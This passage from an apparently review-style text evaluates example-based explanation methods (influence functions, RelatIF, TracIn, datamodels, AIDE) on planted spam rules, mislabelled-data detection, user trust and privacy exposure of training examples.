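One can test for this by counting the planted messages in explanations of targets that don't meet the condition. If influence functions returned 93% French followers for French targets and 90% for English spam, the score of 0.93 would mostly reflect their general tendency to return high-loss examples. If they returned only 5% for English spam, the explanations would be specific to the rule. For the gradient-based methods, this control requires explaining more messages but no further training. Nematov and colleagues don't report it.

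Two results in the table suggest that high loss isn't the whole explanation. TracIn had the most repetitive explanations in the image experiment and also tended to select high-loss examples, but it scored only between 0.22 and 0.38 here. Selecting high-loss examples is therefore not enough to score well, although TracIn may have selected other high-loss messages. Datamodels scored 0.90 and 0.80 for the French rule. Because datamodel scores don't contain the residual, this is the best evidence in the experiment that the French messages influence how the classifier treats French targets.

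### Finding the rule by resemblance

An explainer can also score well without using the classifier at all. The closest match to a French message is likely to be another French message, whatever labels the two have. In Hanawa and colleagues' subclass test, baselines that compared raw inputs succeeded 62% of the time using cosine similarity and 64% using distance, about twice as often as influence functions.

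They therefore added a model randomisation test, which ranks the training examples once with the trained model and once with a randomly initialised one. If the two rankings largely agree, the score depends little on what the model learned. The raw-input comparisons failed this test, while influence functions, RelatIF and the gradient cosine passed. Nematov and colleagues report neither a nearest-neighbour search nor a randomised model for the spam rules, so it is unclear how much of any score could come from resemblance alone.

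This matters most for AIDE, because it selects messages partly by their proximity to the target. For the French rule, proximity alone would put French messages at the top of the candidate list. AIDE's large gain on short-question followers could have the same cause, since short questions may well have similar embeddings.

AIDE has another advantage in the scoring because it groups messages by label. When a French target is classified as spam, French ham can't appear among the supporters. The other explainers, as described, rank messages by influence alone, so a message with the wrong label can take up a place in the list.

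Nematov and colleagues developed AIDE and ran the comparison themselves. They tuned AIDE's weights by trial for each task and implemented the other methods from the published instructions. They don't say whether they chose the weights before looking at the planted rules. They also don't report how many targets they explained, how much the scores vary between training runs, or how long the lists were in the AIDE paper. The large gap between influence functions and RelatIF is unlikely to be noise, but the 0.06 gap between AIDE and influence functions on French followers could be.

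### When the classifier learns a slightly different rule

The correctness measure counts the examples that meet the condition as the researchers wrote it, but the classifier may have learned a slightly different one. It could reach 0.92 on the digit rule by recognising phone numbers, or 0.85 on the short-question rule by treating most brief questions as spam. An accurate explanation might then include a question of 35 characters, which would count as an error.

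*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) describes this difficulty for explanations that score input features. In one example, the importance scores built into a synthetic dataset disagree with the decision boundary of a neural network trained on it. An explanation that matches the network would look wrong when compared with those scores. One could check the spam classifier for such a mismatch by testing it on near misses, such as questions slightly over 30 characters or messages with three digits in a row.

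Some researchers avoid the problem by writing the classifier as a set of rules instead of training it, as *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) notes in a review of such tests. They then know the correct explanation exactly. This doesn't work for example-based explanations, because a classifier written this way has no training examples.

Testing a planted rule on images would still require a trained network, but suitable data exist. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) uses synthetic images in which 16 visual concepts can appear. Two known rules define each class, and four of the concepts do not affect the class. The paper uses the dataset to test a different kind of explanation, but the four irrelevant concepts would be a useful control here. If an explainer returned images that share an irrelevant concept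 with the target as often as images that share a relevant one, it would be selecting images by resemblance rather than by the rule.

Even with a perfect score, a user might not discover the rule. If an explanation contained five French spam messages as supporters and five French ham messages as opposers, both scores would be 1. But the user would see equal numbers of spam and ham, although the training data contain four times as many followers as breakers. The user couldn't tell from the counts which label is the rule and which is the exception.

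Nematov and colleagues also knew which rule they were looking for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) planted misleading signals in training data and tested several kinds of explanation, including rankings of training examples. It concludes that explanations often help to confirm a signal someone already suspects, but seem to do poorly at revealing unexpected ones. A user would probably notice if every message in an explanation were in French, but would find it much harder to notice that every message was under 30 characters long.

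## When a class outlier is a good explanation

The text messages that broke a planted labelling rule had high losses, but a user trying to discover the rule would want to see them. Barshan and colleagues, who designed RelatIF to keep high-loss examples out of explanations, write that such examples may be what someone wants when debugging a model but can be unsatisfying for an end user. Whether a class outlier is useful therefore depends on who reads the explanation and on the target.

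### Finding label errors

Koh and Liang used influence scores to look for mislabelled emails. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the 4,147 training emails, trained a logistic regression to recognise spam, and simulated a person who checks the emails in a given order and corrects the wrong labels. Over 40 repetitions, ordering the emails by self-influence worked better than ordering them by loss or at random.

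In logistic regression, the self-influence of an email with residual $r$ and features $x$ is

$$r^2\,(x^{\top}H^{-1}x).$$

The loss depends only on the residual, so the advantage must come from the second factor, which is large for emails with rare words. A model can fit a wrong label on such an email fairly easily because few other emails contradict it. The residual may then be modest, but the large second factor partly makes up for that.

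In linear regression, self-influence is proportional to the squared residual times the leverage, so a point with high leverage can still score low if the model fits its label almost perfectly. In the earlier regression on four points, changing the far point's label from 10 to 4 left it with a residual of only −0.18. The product is 0.03 for the altered point and 1.24 for the point (2, 0), so the wrong label ranks last of the four. Removing the altered point and refitting the line increases the error at that point from 0.18 to 6. The formula doesn't capture this increase because it describes only the effect of a tiny change in the point's weight.

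Large networks can fit wrong labels as closely as correct ones. Li, Fan and colleagues compared scores in eight settings with mislabelled CIFAR pictures, and self-influence computed from the finished model was never noticeably better than the loss at finding the wrong labels. (Their version omits the inverse Hessian, which supplied the factor that helped Koh and Liang.) In seven of the eight settings, the loss after two epochs separated wrong from correct labels better than TracIn summed over five checkpoints. A developer who has kept an early copy of the model may not need influence scores to find mislabelled examples.

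Mislabeled examples are harder to detect when the wrong label is a similar class. When the same researchers moved 40% of the labels in some CIFAR-10 classes to a similar class, such as from cat to dog, the finished model's loss had an AUC of 0.81 and TracIn had 0.91. On CIFAR-100, the AUCs were 0.59 for loss and 0.71 for TracIn. These mistakes are closer to class outliers than random flips are. The researchers' own method, which compares the pattern of an example's gradient under two labels, still reached 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on CIFAR-100.

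Removing the examples that this method flagged and retraining raised test accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.6 percentage points on average. Removing the same number of random examples changed it by less than two points. In 11 of the settings, removing the examples with the highest final loss gave an average accuracy of 85.8%, compared with 90.2% after removing the flagged examples.

Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, compared four ways of using TracIn scores to flag suspect training examples, on three image datasets and three tabular ones. Self-influence was best at finding randomly flipped labels, but it did worse when few labels were wrong or when all the errors were in one class. They didn't include the loss as a baseline.

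The worst of the four methods summed an example's influence over a clean validation set. This can fail because positive and negative influences cancel. In the earlier table of scores, the outlier labelled "fish" scored 0.24 for the goldfish, 0.16 for the shark and −0.40 for the dog. If the three targets have equally large residuals, the outlier's influences sum to zero, so the example with the largest effects looks harmless.

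None of the four methods reliably found anomalies, such as pictures from a different dataset that the researchers added under one of the existing labels. The network classified all these pictures correctly, so they probably had low losses, like the handwritten zeros among the frogs and aeroplanes.

A person still has to inspect the suspect examples. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, many of the digits with the highest self-influence were ambiguous, badly distorted or similar to another digit. One was a barely legible "2" that looks more like a 1. A list of class outliers like this is useful to a developer even when some of the labels turn out to be right.

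### Tracing a wrong prediction

A developer may instead look for the training examples that caused one wrong prediction. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) notes that the gradients of mislabelled examples tend to be large and to point away from those of normal examples, so mislabelled examples should stand out among the opposers.

*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) gives two examples. For a misclassified handwritten digit, all ten of the most harmful training images had flipped labels. For a misclassified chest X-ray, only three of the ten did, and some of the harmful scans had odd patterns or artefacts. The paper treats three out of ten as significant because only 20% of the training labels were flipped. But ten scans picked at random would include three or more flipped labels about a third of the time.

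Unusual examples with correct labels can also explain an error. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on the records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Three of the 24 children under ten in the original data had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who hadn't, leaving three who had and one who hadn't, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set.

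For one of these misclassified children, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The three who had returned to hospital contributed to the error, and the fourth counted against it. This influence was not apparent from the model's weights, because 14 of its 127 features had a larger weight than the one that marks a patient as a child. An explainer that penalises rare features might have left these four patients out.

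Nematov and colleagues describe a similar case from the dog and fish pictures. The model classified a fish as a dog, and the supporters and opposers that AIDE selected all showed people. The researchers suspected that the model associated people with dogs, and they found other misclassified fish pictures that also contained people. They don't report how many fish pictures with people the model classified correctly, so their suspicion is plausible but untested.

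### Ambiguous targets

For an ambiguous target, a similar class outlier may show how the annotators labelled such cases. Nematov and colleagues illustrate this with a test photograph of both a dog and a fish, which was labelled "fish" but which the model predicted to be "dog". The supporters that AIDE returned had features of dogs and of water. The opposers suggested that the annotators might have labelled pictures with both animals "fish". Nematov and colleagues conclude that the training data may have contained too few such pictures for the model to learn this rule.

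RelatIF doesn't favour high-loss examples, but it can also return an outlier that closely resembles the target. Barshan and colleagues used it on an ambiguous picture of a plane, which their network classified as a bird while giving both classes a high probability. They retrieved the most relevant training pictures for each label and judged that the target looked more like the planes.

For such targets, Nematov and colleagues found that datamodels might explain the opposite of the model's prediction, because about 20% of the networks used to compute the scores disagreed with the model being explained.

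Their other example is a text message that asks whether the reader realises that in about 40 years there will be thousands of old ladies with tattoos. The message looks like neither an advertisement nor an ordinary message to a friend, but it is labelled "spam", and the classifier predicted that label. AIDE returned three supporters, all labelled "spam". One is a joke that everyone who drives slower than you is an idiot and everyone faster is a maniac. Another is about how soon a child who fears the dark becomes a teenager who wants to stay out all night. Nematov and colleagues infer that the annotators treated aphorisms as spam and that the classifier learned this.

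The third supporter fits this account less well, because it is an affectionate message about how much fun life has become since the recipient arrived. The three opposers, which are complaints about privacy or discussions of money for alcohol and weed, aren't aphorisms either. The inference is therefore based on only two messages. One could check it by counting how many aphorisms in the training data are labeled "spam".

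Nematov and colleagues chose the targets themselves and call these comparisons anecdotes. They don't report the losses of the messages in the explanation. The two jokes are odd examples of spam, but the classifier may have fitted them well if it had learned to treat aphorisms as spam. In that case, their loss would be low even though a human reader would consider them outliers.

### End users and trust

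Barshan and colleagues object to using class outliers to explain clear predictions to end users. They argue that an unusual or misclassified training example doesn't inspire confidence in the model, and that using the same example to explain several very different inputs, such as one high-loss digit for several test digits, is unintuitive and may undermine the user's trust.

The RelatIF paper didn't test this with users, and says a large user study could clarify the method's strengths and weaknesses. Its argument also assumes that an explanation should increase trust. A user who trusts the model less after seeing the odd digit may be reacting sensibly if the digit really does affect all those predictions, but the loss of trust is undeserved if the explainer has exaggerated the digit's role.

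Barshan and colleagues cite two studies of trust. Zhou and colleagues (2019) showed people a model's predictions together with the most influential training examples, and Cai and colleagues (2019) compared the effects of different types of examples. Both studies predate RelatIF, so neither compared it with influence functions.

Nematov and colleagues tested AIDE on 33 unpaid volunteers, from professors to master's students. The participants saw explanations of a correct, a wrong and an ambiguous prediction, and rated several statements about each. The numbers who agreed at least somewhat that the explanation helped them understand the prediction were:

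| Prediction | Agreed, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Correct | 31 |
| Wrong | 26 |
| Ambiguous | 24 |

Agreement was lowest for the ambiguous prediction, even though Nematov and colleagues consider similar outliers most useful in that case. With so few examples, the difference may come from the particular pictures.

The participants saw no explanations from other methods because Nematov and colleagues feared that people would recognise AIDE's four lists as the researchers' own method and rate them favourably. They suggest adding a control group that sees only existing methods, which would require more participants. Without one, the study can't show whether people prefer explanations with or without class outliers. The study also measured whether people felt they understood the prediction, but Nematov and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems.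 Asking participants to predict the model's answers to new inputs would test their understanding more directly.

### Privacy

Showing training examples can also expose the people they describe. In *Privacy Risks of Explaining Machine Learning Models* (2019), Shokri, Strobel and Zick requested influence-function explanations for examples in the training data. If an example appears in its own explanation, anyone with a copy of that example can confirm that the model trained on it. For a hospital model, this could confirm that a certain person was a patient.

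The experiments used the dog and fish pictures with an InceptionV3 network, and samples of 4,000 diabetic patient records with a linear model. The table shows how often an example appeared in its own explanation.

| Group | 1 example shown | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dog and fish pictures | 26% | 36% | 39% |
| Pictures with birds | 64% | 85% | 90% |
| Lion fish | 9% | 42% | 51% |
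| All patients | 34% | 64% | 77% |
| Patients aged 0–10 | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Patients aged 0–20 | 20% | 58% | 92% |

Most of the small groups were more exposed than average, but lion fish and the patients aged 0–20 were less exposed when the explanation was short. The differences between ethnic groups were small. Shokri and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Patients aged 0–10 made up less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than four people per sample.

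Class outliers seem especially likely to appear in their own explanations. One of the pictures that consistently did so is labelled "fish" but shows a fish and a more prominent dog. This is expected, because self-influence grows with the square of the residual.

Reducing repetition doesn't solve the privacy problem and may expose more people's data. When Barshan and colleagues counted the MNIST training images that appeared in lists of five, RelatIF had returned about half of the training set, roughly six times as many images as influence functions. With medical records, influence functions would repeatedly show the records of a small group of unusual patients, while RelatIF would show those of many more patients.

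### Resemblance and repetition

An outlier that affects many predictions is still important to a developer. Koh and Liang imperceptibly altered a training photograph that shows both a dog and a fish, then retrained the top layer of their network. The change flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 test pictures of one dog. A developer would want to know that the model depends so heavily on one ambiguous picture, but this is a fact about the whole model and doesn't give a specific reason for any of the 16 predictions.

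The control missing from the planted-rule experiment would also separate these two uses. If a photograph with both animals appears mainly in explanations for similar pictures, its label may show the user how the annotators handled such cases. If it appears for nearly every target, the user learns almost nothing from it about any one of them. A developer still needs to see it, but only once, in a report on the whole model.
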